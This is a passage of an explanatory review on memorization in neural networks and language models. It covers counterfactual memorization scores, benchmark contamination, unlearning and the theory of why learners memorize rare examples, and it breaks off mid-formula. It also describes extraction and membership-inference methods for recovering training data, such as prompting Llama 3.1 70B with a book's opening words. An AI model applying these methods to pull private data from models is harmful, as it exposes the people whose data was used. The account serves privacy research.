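# Memorization in Neural Networks and What It Shows About Data Extraction, Benchmark Contamination and Unlearning

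## What does it mean to say that a model has memorized its training data?

A model has memorized a training example if its weights retain information about that example that the model could not have inferred from the rest of its training data. The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine what the model outputs. Image generators and classifiers also memorize training data, but much of the recent research concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

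Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, warn their legal readers against picturing memorization as a student learning a poem by heart. Training on a text changes the model's weights, sometimes enough that the model can reproduce the text. The model does not store its training texts as separate files, and even the people who built it usually cannot locate a given piece of information in the weights. Researchers therefore have to infer memorization from the model's behaviour, chiefly from the probabilities it assigns to text.

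### Tokens, loss and the probability of a text

A language model works on tokens, which are short units of text such as a common word, a fragment of a rarer word or a punctuation mark. Given the tokens so far, it computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. In Lemley and Cooper's example, "cat" may get a higher probability than "moon" after "The dog barked at the". To generate text, a program uses these probabilities to pick a token, appends it and repeats. The same prompt can produce different outputs if the program draws tokens at random, but it should produce the same output every time if the program always takes the most probable token, a method called greedy decoding.

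In training, the loss on each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next in the text. The loss is zero for a probability of 1, about 0.69 for one half, and about 6.9 for one in a thousand. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss over the whole dataset. The loss falls when the model learns a rule of grammar or stores the one continuation that happens to follow a particular sentence, and it is calculated the same way in both cases.

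The probability of a longer continuation comes from multiplication. If *p*₁ is the probability of its first token given the prompt, *p*₂ the probability of its second token given the prompt and the first, and so on, then the whole continuation has probability

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ.

The probability that a model generates a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it shrinks quickly as the passage gets longer. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, calculate that 50 tokens with a probability of 90% each have a combined probability of 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. At 99% each, the result is about 60%, so a passage that would have appeared about once in 200 attempts now appears more often than not. Ordinary prose has many places where several words would work equally well. Even an excellent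 model should therefore give a tiny probability to the exact wording of a long passage it has never seen, and a large probability needs an explanation.

### Memorization and generalization

A model may reproduce text from its training data without having memorized it. Given "one, two, three, four", any competent model will count on to twenty with near certainty at each step. The sequence is surely in its training data many times over, but the model would also continue a count that nobody had ever written down. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) makes this point about numbered sequences and repeated phrases, which a model can reproduce perfectly from the pattern alone.

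Suppose the prompt is "You can reach Ilse Brandt at home on", and the continuation is her private telephone number. No general pattern predicts the digits, so a model that gives the correct ones a high probability learned them from a text that contained them. Generalization is predicting text from patterns that the rest of the training data supports, and memorization is the part of the model's success on a text that those patterns cannot explain.

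Many cases are less clear than these two. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, consider a training example that asks for 2¹⁰⁰ and gives the 31-digit answer. The same output could come from a model that can do the arithmetic or from a weaker model that has stored the digits. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, give the example of "The murder was committed by", which a model may well complete with "John Doe" because that is a common placeholder name. They compared the probability of a continuation after its own opening words with its average probability after other openings drawn from the training data. In the largest Llama and OPT models they examined, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that earlier methods would have labelled memorized appeared to be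 merely common. Their measure is a substitute for retraining that takes less computation, and it correlated at 0.71 with the results of actual retraining on a sample of 50 sequences, so the exact share is uncertain, but the overcount still appears large.

What a model memorizes also depends on which rules it can learn. In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned (further trained) language models on synthetic job applications. Each applicant had a portal number, computed from six details in the file by a rule that the text never stated. Only the difficulty of the rule changed between versions of the experiment. When the rule was easy, the models learned it within a few passes through the data and could derive the numbers from the files. Tests without the files showed that they had memorized almost none. When the rule was too hard to find, the models could lower their loss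 only by associating each number with the applicant's name and identifier, and they memorized more of the numbers.

### Four ways of observing memorization

Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen (2024) note in their survey, *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models*, that memorization in language models has no universally accepted definition. Researchers have approached it in at least four ways.

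The most direct way to test whether models memorize a given example is to train some with it and others without it, then compare how well they predict it. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) applied this comparison to language models. It defines a document as memorized when models predict it accurately only if they trained on it.

Another approach is extraction, in which a tester gives the model the first part of a training text, the prefix, and checks whether it produces the continuation, the suffix. Cooper and colleagues obtained a near-exact copy of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from the openly released model Llama 3.1 70B by prompting it with only the book's first few words. The same procedure failed on Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, which was also in the training data. Lemley and Cooper report that the model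 produced plausible prose with some of the right character names but did not reproduce the book's text. Checks for exact wording can miss leaked information. In an example from Satvaty and colleagues, a model trained on "John Smith's phone number is 012345678" writes a different sentence about telephoning him that contains the same number.

Membership inference means using a model's behaviour on a given text to decide whether the text was in the training data (a member) or not (a non-member). It does not require the model to reproduce the text. In the simplest version, the tester measures the model's loss on the text and treats an unusually low value as a sign of membership.

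The last approach measures memorization by how much the model can compress a text. The better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits are needed to encode the text. Morris and colleagues count as memorization only the bits saved beyond those that a second model, which captures the general patterns of the language, would save.

These approaches can lead to different conclusions about a single document. Suppose Ilse Brandt's number appears in one 400-token letter from her dentist, and the rest of the letter is a standard privacy notice found in thousands of others. A model trained without the letter has a one in 100 million chance of guessing the eight digits, while the model trained on it gives them a probability of one in 1,000.

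Comparing the two models shows that training on the letter made the number 100,000 times more probable but barely changed the probability of the notice, which the model can learn just as well from the other letters. An extraction test gives nearly the opposite result. The model recites the notice when prompted with its opening, but when prompted with the words before the number, it gets the digits wrong 999 times in 1,000, so a tester who tries once will conclude that the number is safe. A membership test based on the letter's average loss may detect nothing, because the gain on the number, about 11.5 units of loss, averages only 0.03 per token over the whole letter. Measuring compression gives a result similar to the comparison of models, with about 17 bits memorized for the number and almost none for the notice. Brandt would care about the 17 bits, while a law firm that claimed copyright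 in the notice would care that the model can recite it.

Experiments support this. Zhang and colleagues found that near-duplicate articles about stock options, differing mainly in company names and prices, scored below 0.04 on their with-and-without comparison, while an unusual announcement in capital letters scored 0.65. Heavy duplication makes a text easier to extract but reduces the effect of any single copy. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) found no correlation between the success of membership inference and extraction. In *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, Che, Xu and Yuan (2026) prove that, for the loss-based scores in common use, a low score on the with-and-without comparison does not guarantee low extractability, nor does low extractability guarantee a low score. Their proof relies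 on specially constructed models, so it shows that the two measures can disagree completely, but not how often they do so after ordinary training.

### False positives and reference models

Any of these measurements can mislead, and the error that matters most in an accusation is the false positive, where a test wrongly marks a text as seen in training. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a test run on 10,000 books that a developer never used would wrongly flag about 100 of them. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured the problem on OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data is public. When they asked it to continue Wikipedia passages by ten tokens, it reproduced the exact continuation of unseen passages about 24% as often as that of training passages. Counting every match as memorization would have been wrong for roughly a quarter of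 them.

The non-members in such a check have to be texts that were really absent from the training data. A held-out news article is a poor non-member if a lightly edited copy appears in that data, so Cooper and colleagues also require that the data contain no near-duplicate. However, a failed extraction does not show that a text is a non-member, as *Sandman Slim* illustrates.

A tester can estimate how a model would perform on a text if it had not seen that text by training a reference model in the same way on different data. With many reference models, some trained on the text and some not, the tester can compare the target model's loss on the text with the distribution of losses in each group and judge which group it resembles. This takes a lot of compute. Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models for their study, and the largest had about a billion parameters, which is small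 by current standards.

What counts as memorization depends largely on the baseline. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues show that most existing scores compare the probability the model gives a text with some baseline, and that they differ mainly in which baseline they use. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a model on half of its case records. Compared with a general-purpose language model, the fine-tuned model will seem to have memorized a great deal, even about patients whose records it never saw, because it has learned how diagnoses follow from case descriptions and the general model has not. A baseline model trained on the other half of the records has learned this too, so comparing against it cancels out the shared skill and leaves something closer to memorization of individual patients.

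### Who depends on the answer

The people whose data went into a model have the most obvious stake. Patients and job applicants worry about disclosure, and authors worry about copying. Lemley and Cooper count more than one hundred pending lawsuits over generative AI and copyright. Courts have begun to consider whether a model is a copy of what it memorized. A German court held that ChatGPT incorporated a copy of song lyrics that appeared in its outputs, while an English court reached the opposite conclusion about the image generator Stable Diffusion.

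Memorization can also make benchmark scores misleading. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions used to compare models, and many benchmarks are public. If the questions or answers were in the training data, which is called contamination, a high score may reflect recall rather than skill. Someone choosing a model for new work wants to know how it would have scored without having been trained on the test.

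Some people have been told that a model no longer holds their data, or that its developer has removed dangerous knowledge from it. Che and colleagues observe that erasure requests under the European Union's data protection law presuppose that someone can verify the removal. They also point to earlier work in which models certified as having "unlearned" a text produced it again after light further training on loosely related public material. A model's refusal to repeat a text is therefore weak evidence that the model no longer holds it.

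All three groups need to know how the model would have behaved without the data, but they usually have no model trained without it. An outsider rarely knows the full training set or exact training procedure of a commercial system, and could not afford to repeat the training anyway. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that this defeats most attempts to prove the use of someone's data by membership inference, because the false-positive rate is defined over models trained without that data. Testing the existing model on unseen texts does not solve the problem, because it changes the text while keeping the same model. The developer knows the training data and procedure but would still have to pay for retraining, and retraining a model separately for every disputed text is infeasible at the scale of current systems.

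## How is the effect of one training example measured?

Retraining without a disputed text is out of reach for a commercial chatbot, but researchers can do it with small models, and the main measure of memorization depends on it. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defined the measure for classifiers, which are models that assign each input a label from a fixed list. If example *i* is an image *xᵢ* with the label *yᵢ*, its memorization score is

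mem(*i*) = Pr[*h*(*xᵢ*) = *yᵢ*] − Pr[*h*₋ᵢ(*xᵢ*) = *yᵢ*],

where *h* is a model trained on the whole dataset and *h*₋ᵢ is a model trained in the same way on everything except example *i*. The formula uses probabilities because training is partly random. It starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, so two runs on the same data produce different models. The first term is the share of such runs that give the image its label after training on it, and the second is the share that do so without having trained on it.

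*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun et al., 2026) illustrates the score with a photograph of a cat labelled "chair". Models trained on the photograph can learn to answer "chair", but models trained without it will not, so its score is close to 1. A correctly labelled photograph of an ordinary cat scores close to 0, because models can learn the answer from other photographs of cats. An image that no model learns, even when it is in the training data, also scores 0.

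Feldman suggests calling a label memorized when its score passes a fixed level, such as 0.5. He also shows that the average score over a dataset equals, in expectation, the gap between a model's accuracy on its training data and on new data. If a classifier labels 99% of its training images correctly but only 75% of new ones, the average score is about 0.24.

A language model has no single label to get right, so Zhang and colleagues replaced the label with a general measure of performance, *M*. Their score for a document *x*, which they call counterfactual memorization, is

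mem(*x*) = average *M* on *x* of models trained with *x* − average *M* on *x* of models trained without *x*.

For *M* they used accuracy per token. At each position they gave the model the true preceding text, checked whether its most probable next token was the right one, and averaged the results over the document. Like average loss, this measure barely changes when the model memorizes a short secret in a long document, such as Ilse Brandt's number in her dentist's letter. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring only the sensitive tokens and using log-probabilities, which can increase even when the right digit is not yet the most probable token.

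### The cost of leaving one example out

Taken literally, Feldman's definition requires a separate set of training runs for every example. Each set needs many runs because the random differences between runs can be larger than the effect of a single example. Estimating one example's effect with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 100 runs, so a dataset of 50,000 images would require five million.

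In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) removed most of this noise by controlling the randomness exactly. They trained 32 copies of GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters, in eight groups of four. The models in each group were bit-for-bit identical until training step 200 of 9,536. At that step, three of the four each received a different 194-token passage in one of the step's 256 sequences, and the fourth received none. Two of the passages were ordinary prose and the third was random characters.

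Fifty steps later, models that had trained on one of the prose passages had a loss on it about 0.04 lower than models that had received the other passage instead. This held in all eight groups for both passages. By the end of training, Speck and Shepard could no longer detect a difference. The test was sensitive enough to detect an effect of the original size for one passage but not for the other, so the second null result is only weak evidence that the effect had faded. Each passage also appeared only once, early in the training of a small model, and later or repeated exposure may well have a larger lasting effect. Each run took 9.8 hours, and studying the three short texts took more than 300 hours in total.

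### Training on random subsets

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, use the same training runs to score every example. They train each model on a random subset of the data, so any given example is in some models' training data and missing from others'. To score an example, they group the models by whether they trained on it and take the difference in average performance between the two groups.

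Suppose a dataset has four documents: a personal letter, two nearly identical privacy notices (A and B) and a garbled product listing. A researcher trains one model on each of the six possible pairs of documents. The accuracies below are invented.

| Model | Trained on | Accuracy on letter | Accuracy on notice A | Accuracy on listing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | letter, notice A | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.08 |
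| 2 | letter, notice B | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.10 |
| 3 | letter, listing | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| 4 | notice A, notice B | 0.30 | 0.98 | 0.09 |
| 5 | notice A, listing | 0.34 | 0.97 | 0.10 |
| 6 | notice B, listing | 0.32 | 0.94 | 0.11 |

Models 1, 2 and 3 trained on the letter and average 0.88 on it, while the other three average 0.32, so the letter's score is 0.56. The listing scores only 0.02, because even the models that trained on it failed to learn it. Models 1, 4 and 5 trained on notice A and average 0.97 on it, while the other three average 0.76. Notice A's score is therefore 0.21, much lower than the letter's, even though both groups average higher on the notice than on the letter. Two of the three models that did not train on notice A had trained on notice B.

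Six models would be far too few for real data, but Feldman and Zhang prove that the number needed depends on the desired precision, not on the number of examples. By their bound, 400 models trained on random halves of the dataset are enough to estimate every example's score with a typical error of at most about 0.1, so 400 training runs can replace the five million above. The same models can also serve as reference models in membership inference.

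This saving changes the score, which now measures the effect of adding an example to a random part of the dataset, where there are fewer similar examples than in the whole. Larger subsets bring the score closer to Feldman's original but leave fewer models trained without any given example. Feldman and Zhang chose subsets of 70%. Che and colleagues ask researchers to state which version they estimate: removing an example, replacing it with another, or comparing random datasets that do and do not contain it. They prove that the last two give nearly the same result for text that rarely appears in such a dataset, but the proof does not cover text that usually appears several times.

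Ustaomeroglu and colleagues use only two models, one trained on each half of the data. The difference between the models is informative when averaged over many records but noisy for a single record, because the models also differ in every other record they trained on.

### Which images do classifiers memorize?

Feldman and Zhang applied the method to three standard image collections. They trained 2,000 models on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, 4,000 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and 4,000 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. About 32% of the ImageNet training images scored 0.3 or higher. Images with scores near 1 included unusual views, ambiguous pictures and mislabeled images.

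Removing the 32% of ImageNet images with high memorization scores and retraining lowered accuracy on new images by about 3.4 percentage points. Removing the same number of images at random lowered it by about 2.6 points. If the memorized images had been only noise, removing them should have hurt accuracy less than removing random ones. The finding supports Feldman's theory that a model has to memorize some rare examples to do well on data with many rare cases.

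Feldman and Zhang extended the score to pairs of examples to see where the lost accuracy came from. The influence of a training example on a test example is the difference in accuracy on the *test* example between models trained with and without the training example. An example's memorization score is its influence on itself. In *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025) call the effect of one example on a different one cross-influence. In the invented table, notice B has a cross-influence of 0.18 on notice A, almost as much as notice A's influence on itself.

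In ImageNet, Feldman and Zhang found 1,641 pairs in which a memorized training image raised accuracy on a test image of the same class by at least 0.15. The pairs included 1,462 test images, about 3% of the test set, and 1,298 of these appeared in only one pair. In most pairs, the two images looked alike. The pairs with the largest effects were often near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, so part of the benefit of memorization came from flaws in how the datasets were assembled.

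On CIFAR-100, removing the training images that belonged to such pairs lowered overall accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. Accuracy on the test images in these pairs fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall loss. Memorizing these training images had therefore helped almost only with a few similar test images.

It is less clear whether memorized examples help a model more than typical ones. Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, found a similar result for text classifiers: removing the most memorized examples hurt accuracy more than removing random ones. They estimated the memorization scores with influence functions, which use derivatives to predict how a trained model would change if one example counted slightly less. However, *Scaling Up Influence Functions* (2021), which also used an approximation of this kind, reports that removing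 ImageNet images with *low* scores did more damage than removing those with high scores. That is hard to reconcile with Feldman and Zhang's explanation that most randomly chosen images are easy and add little. The disagreement may come from the estimates, since Speck and Shepard cite earlier research in which influence functions failed to match actual retraining.

A shortcut that Feldman and Zhang tried shows how such estimates can fail. They trained one network on all of CIFAR-100, kept its internal layers fixed, and retrained only the last layer on each subset. This was 720 times faster, but it found only 38 images with scores above 0.25, while full retraining found 18,099. The fixed layers had already been trained on every image, so a model still had information about the images left out of its subset.

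### Which documents do language models memorize?

Zhang and colleagues ran the corresponding experiment on text from news sites (RealNews), general web pages (C4) and English Wikipedia (Wiki40B). For each source, they trained 400 models of about 112 million parameters, each on a random quarter of about two million documents. To check whether they had trained enough models, they compared the rankings from separate groups of models. Agreement was already close to its maximum with 96 models per group.

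The highest-scoring texts had an unusual form, such as passages in capital letters, tables, recipes and pages that mix languages. News reports of specific events came next. One about a Texas student's suspension, for example, scored 0.28. The most difficult documents scored low because models could not learn them even when trained on them, as with the garbled listing.

Reuters supplied more RealNews articles than any other site, but its articles had low scores on average. Scores were high for the United Nations Digital Library, which has many multilingual documents, and for a site of television listings. They were low for a commentary site that often quotes other outlets and for a site that uses the same template to build a page for every US postal code. A high score is therefore a poor indicator of whether a document is sensitive, since a television schedule can score higher than a news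 story about a named teenager.

Heavy training also contributed to the size of these scores. Each model passed over its data 60 times, and its accuracy on new text began to fall after about five passes. Large language models usually make only a few. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, point out that during such long training, a model trained without a text first gets better at predicting it, then gets worse as it memorizes other texts. This decline raises the text's score. They propose using that model's best performance on the text at any point in training as the baseline. Their measure, contextual memorization, never gives a higher score than the usual one computed from the same loss.

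Zhang and colleagues used the same 400 models to trace predictions on held-out news articles back to individual training documents. Most held-out articles did not depend noticeably on any single document. The clearest exception was an article about Israeli archaeologists that appeared in both the training and held-out sets, with web addresses that differed only in "http" and "https". Training on one copy raised accuracy by 0.38 on both copies. For two nearly identical reports about a book by Pope Benedict XVI, the influence was 0.12. For two differently written reports of a turkey recall, it was only 0.04, although the training report's own memorization score was 0.21. Most of what the models had memorized from that report was specific details, such as product codes, that the other report lacked.

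Zhang and colleagues also looked for influences on 24,576 texts generated by Grover, a larger model trained on RealNews, and found fewer and weaker ones. These results are indirect evidence of how Grover came to write the texts, because the influence scores measure effects on the small models' predictions of them.

### Why repeated text scores low

The measure is meant to filter out what many documents share, such as stock phrases, widely known facts and templates. Among about 38,000 RealNews articles with near-duplicates, Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.39 between an article's score and its number of near-duplicates. The measure helps find rare information, but it can miss text that a model reproduces easily.

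Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* by fine-tuning 1,000 copies of GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, each on a random half of 1,500 question-and-answer records. They had added four near-copies of each of 100 records, changing one token of the answer in each copy. Records with near-copies had an average memorization score of 0.50, measured in units of loss, against 1.41 for unique records. Yet when the researchers prompted the models with the questions, the answers overlapped with the originals about five times as much for records with near-copies (0.36 against 0.07 on BLEU, which measures textual overlap from 0 to 1).

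The effect of a single document is thus of little use to a patient whose diagnosis appears in ten letters, or to a songwriter whose lyrics appear on a thousand websites. Each document may have little effect on the model, but the patient wants to know what the model would reveal without any of the ten letters, and the songwriter wants to know what it would produce without any copy of the song. In the invented example, the score for notice A is 0.21, but the model's accuracy on it falls by 0.57, from 0.97 to 0.40, when both notices are missing.

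Researchers can address this by removing everything that belongs to the person or the work together. Triantafillou and colleagues describe the same comparison, with a whole set of examples left out, as the established standard for unlearning. Models trained on independently chosen documents are poorly suited to this comparison. If each of ten copies has a 50% chance of being included in a model's training data, only about one model in a thousand will lack all ten. Researchers therefore have to decide in advance which documents belong together and include or exclude them as a group.

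Grouping also requires finding the copies. Meeus and colleagues suggest examining how much every training example influences a text, not just how much the text influences itself. For a unique record, the largest influence was on average about nine times the second largest, but for records with near-copies it was only 1.3 times as large. In CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, they used this ratio to find a pair of near-identical pictures. Both pictures had an influence of 0.67 on the model's prediction for one of them.

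### A cheaper substitute

The prior-aware metric of Tiwari and colleagues needs only one trained model. For a prefix *p* and suffix *s*, it is the ratio

*P*(*s* | *p*) / *P*(*s*),

where *P*(*s*) is the suffix's average probability after 5,000 random prefixes. Tiwari and colleagues count a text as memorized if the suffix is likely enough after its own prefix to pose a risk of extraction, at least 1% for a four-token name, and if the ratio is higher than is typical of stock phrases such as "Thank you for your time and consideration".

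The metric can show that a suffix is common even in a text that occurs only once. Of 1,000 passages that each appear once in the Pile, a large public training set, earlier methods would call some memorized, but the metric classified about 40% of these as merely common.

The metric has a correlation of 0.71 with the full measure, so each score accounts for about half of the variation in the other. That figure comes from a small GPT-2 model and Wikipedia passages that each end in a name, and the rank correlation was slightly lower, at 0.65. Tiwari and colleagues recommend the metric for ranking texts rather than as a replacement for the full score, and they have not adapted it to models further trained as chatbots.

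The metric can understate or overstate memorization. It understates memorization when training makes a model likely to produce a suffix after many different prefixes, because the denominator rises along with the numerator. Tiwari and colleagues saw signs of this among the passages with the highest counterfactual scores. The metric overstates memorization when a suffix follows from its prefix by a rule, as in counting. The right numbers are very unlikely after a random prefix, so the ratio is very large even though the model did not need to memorize them.

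## Why would a good learner need to memorize?

Statisticians have traditionally treated memorization as a sign that training has gone wrong. A model that fits every oddity in its data should do worse on new data, so the usual advice is to regularize, which means penalizing complexity so that the model learns broad patterns and ignores outliers. Modern classifiers do well without following this advice. Feldman notes that they typically label 95% to 100% of their training examples correctly, even when they label only 50% to 80% of new ones correctly. Large datasets inevitably contain some wrong labels, so a classifier with a near-perfect training score must have memorized some of them.

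Feldman argues that when data contains many rare cases, a learner (any procedure that turns training data into a model) has to memorize to reach the best possible accuracy.

### The long tail

A class such as "bird" is a mixture of many smaller groups, or subpopulations, like different species photographed close up or against the sky. A few groups are common and many are rare, a pattern called a long tail. In a Zipf distribution, the standard example, the second most common group is half as frequent as the most common, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. A sample from such a mixture contains many singletons, each the only example of its group.

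Suppose a dataset of 50,000 pictures includes one photograph of an owl in flight at dusk, and nothing else in the data reveals that it shows a bird. If one new picture in 50,000 is of this kind, memorizing the label makes the learner right about one more picture in 50,000, and thousands of such labels add up to a noticeable gain. If only one new picture in a billion is of this kind, memorizing the label gains almost nothing. The learner can't tell from the photograph which case applies. In Feldman's model, memorizing a useless label does no harm, but ignoring a useful one lowers accuracy, so the best learner memorizes both.

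In one of his examples, worked through here for a sample of 10,000, half of all data comes from 5,000 rare groups, each with a frequency of 1 in 10,000. The other half comes from 50 million extremely rare groups, each with a frequency of 1 in 100 million. The sample will contain about 1,840 singletons from the rare groups and nearly 5,000 from the extremely rare ones. Memorizing the 1,840 labels helps with about 18% of future data, while memorizing the other 5,000 helps with almost none. A learner that knew the true frequencies could skip those 5,000 with almost no loss of accuracy. Without the frequencies, every singleton has the same 27% chance of being useful, so the learner has to memorize them all to keep the useful labels.

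### The cost of an unfitted example

Feldman turns this argument into an inequality. For any learner *A* and a dataset of *n* examples,

error(*A*) ≥ opt + τ₁ × (expected number of singletons that *A* gets wrong).

Here opt is the lowest error that any learner could reach from the same data without access to the frequencies. The cost of each wrong singleton is

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹],

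where α is the frequency of a randomly chosen group and E denotes an average. A group with frequency α appears exactly once in *n* draws with probability *n*α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹, so τ₁ is the average frequency of the groups that appeared exactly once. If a model is wrong about a singleton, it is wrong about the whole group, and τ₁ is the share of future data that it can expect to lose.

The proof separates the groups that appear in the sample from those that do not. The best answer for a group in the sample is the label that came with it, and for a missing group it is whichever label seems most likely. These choices are independent, so each failure to repeat a known label increases the error, with no offsetting gain on the missing groups. The complete theorem has similar terms for groups that appear twice, three times and so on.

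With 50,000 groups whose frequencies follow Zipf's law and a sample of *n* = 50,000, about 17% of the examples, or 8,500, are singletons. If there are ten equally common classes, a learner that guesses the singletons' labels gets about 7,650 wrong. Each wrong label adds τ₁, about 0.47/*n*, to the learner's error, so together they add 7,650 × 0.47/50,000, or about 7 percentage points. The best possible error in this setting is about 15%, so a learner that does not memorize singletons will have an error of about 22%.

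The loss is this large because many groups have a frequency near 1/*n*. Feldman proves that if every group is either much more common or much rarer than that, ignoring singletons causes almost no loss, however many there are.

The argument also applies when some labels are wrong. Suppose someone replaces 20% of the labels with random ones. A singleton's label is still by far the best guess, so memorizing it is still the best policy, and each failure to memorize one adds at least 80% as much error as before. But when a mislabeled picture comes from a common group, the learner can infer the right label from the group's other pictures, and memorizing the wrong one can do harm.

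If the other examples do not reveal a singleton's label, a model must memorize the singleton to fit it. If models that never saw the owl photograph guess "bird" one time in ten, a model trained on it that always gets it right has a memorization score of 0.9.

### From labels to text

The inequality above treats each group as a single item that can reappear. Real photographs almost never repeat exactly, so a model could in principle be wrong about every training picture and still do well on new ones. Feldman rules this out by assuming coupling, meaning that the model's answer on a training example tends to match its answers on new examples from the same group. The weaker the coupling, the less error on new examples is added by leaving a singleton unfitted. He proves that coupling holds for nearest-neighbour classifiers, which copy the label of the most similar training example, if the groups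 form tight clusters. He also proves it for some linear classifiers. For neural networks he argues only that it is likely, but the pairs of similar training and test images that Feldman and Zhang later found are direct evidence for it.

The theorem also requires labels that are hard to predict from the rest of the data. This may be because there is no pattern, or because the pattern is too difficult for the learner, as with the hardest rules for portal numbers in *TRAP*.

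It is less clear that the theorem applies to text. A label from a list of ten contains little more than three bits of information, and a model can memorize "bird" without storing the photograph. One can treat each next token in a text as a label, but then coupling is in doubt, because memorizing Ilse Brandt's telephone number helps a model predict only other texts that contain the number, and there may be none. In a real example, Zhang and colleagues' models memorized product codes from a turkey recall report.

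### Storing irrelevant details

*When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2021) showed that some tasks require a model to store nearly everything in an example, including details irrelevant to the task.

In one task, each example is a long string of bits from one of many groups. Each group fixes a small number of the bits, and the rest are random. The learner gets labeled strings, often only one per group, and must produce a model that assigns new strings to the right groups.

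Suppose there are 1,000 groups of 10,000-bit strings, each group fixes 600 of the bits, and the training data contains one string from each group. Two strings from the same group agree on the 600 fixed bits and about half of the others, or about 5,300 bits. Unrelated strings agree on about 5,000, give or take 50. A model that stores all 1,000 training strings can therefore identify a new string's group by finding the closest match, and it will be right more than 99% of the time. If the positions of the fixed bits were known, the model would need to store only about 20 of those bits per group, with their positions, which takes less than 300 bits. But a single string is not enough to determine which of its bits are fixed. A model that saved space by keeping an arbitrary quarter of each string would choose the wrong group more than half the time.

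Brown and colleagues prove that when the groups fix just enough bits for reliable matching, any learner with close to the best possible accuracy must store a constant fraction of all the bits in its training data, and most of the bits it stores are random. This holds for any algorithm and any form of model, so more sophisticated compression does not avoid the problem.

The other task is a simplified form of language modelling. Each group has a long random reference string. A training example consists of the group's name and the opening of its string, with some bits flipped, and the label is the next bit. At test time, the model gets an opening of a different length and must predict the next bit. That bit may be at any position, so the model has to store the whole opening from training. It has to store the flipped bits too, because nothing distinguishes them from the correct ones. As accuracy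 approaches the best possible, the model must contain essentially all the information in a large subset of its training examples.

These theorems concern the information in a model, which an attacker may be unable to extract. To test whether extraction was possible, Brown and colleagues trained simple classifiers and neural networks on synthetic strings like those in the first task. They then searched for inputs that a classifier assigned to a chosen group with high probability. On average, these searches recovered more than 97% of the bits in singleton examples.

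The proofs assume that the groups are independent, so that learning about one does not help with another. But in real language, someone who has read many letters can tell that a misspelling in a new one is a mistake, even without seeing another letter from the same writer. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that independence is a significant simplification for language and images. They believe weaker versions of their results hold without it, but do not prove any.

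### More examples, less memorization

A second string from the same group would let the learner rule out every bit on which the two differ. In *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025) calculated how quickly the need to memorize falls as the learner gets more examples from a group. For one group at a time, they ask how much a model must retain about *n* training examples to distinguish new members of the group from background data. They exclude information about the group as a whole, since the model is supposed to learn that.

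In their simplest problem, background points scatter around the origin in *d* dimensions, and members of the group scatter around a centre slightly to one side. One example is enough for accurate classification, but the model has to retain on the order of *d* bits about it. With *n* examples, the minimum falls to about *d*/*n* bits in total. Simple learning methods come close to this minimum when *n* is at most √*d*.

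The proof starts from the fact that an accurate model must contain some information about new members of the group, and all of that information comes from the training examples. Any two members resemble each other only weakly, so if the model has seen one example, at most about 1/*d* of what it retains about that example also applies to a new member. It must therefore retain about *d* bits to have one useful bit. With *n* examples, the useful share rises to about *n*/*d*, so the model needs only about *d*/*n* bits.

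For the strings with fixed bits, the requirement falls much faster, in proportion to *d*/4ⁿ. Each further example rules out about half of the remaining random bits. This roughly doubles the share of fixed bits among the remaining candidates, so the model can also store fewer of those candidates. Going from one example to three cuts the requirement to a third for the scattered points, but to a sixteenth for the strings. The examples have to be independent, since ten copies of one string rule out no more bits than a single copy.

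Feldman and colleagues argue that language models face similar problems. A language model represents passages with similar meanings as nearby points and tends to predict similar continuations for them. Its data therefore forms clusters too, many with only a few examples. But real clusters may not have the simple shapes in the theorems, so the argument gives a reason for language models to memorize rare text, but not an estimate of how much they must memorize.

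### When memorization is harmful or avoidable

Noise can reverse the conclusion. Cheng and Barber (2026), in *Is Memorization Helpful or Harmful?*, studied linear regression with at least as many parameters as data points. The model predicts numbers instead of labels, and memorizing means fitting the training data much more closely than its noise would justify. If σ² is the variance of the noise, they prove that the best predictor has an average squared error on its training data between

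σ⁴/(*V* + σ²) and σ⁴/(1/*J* + σ²).

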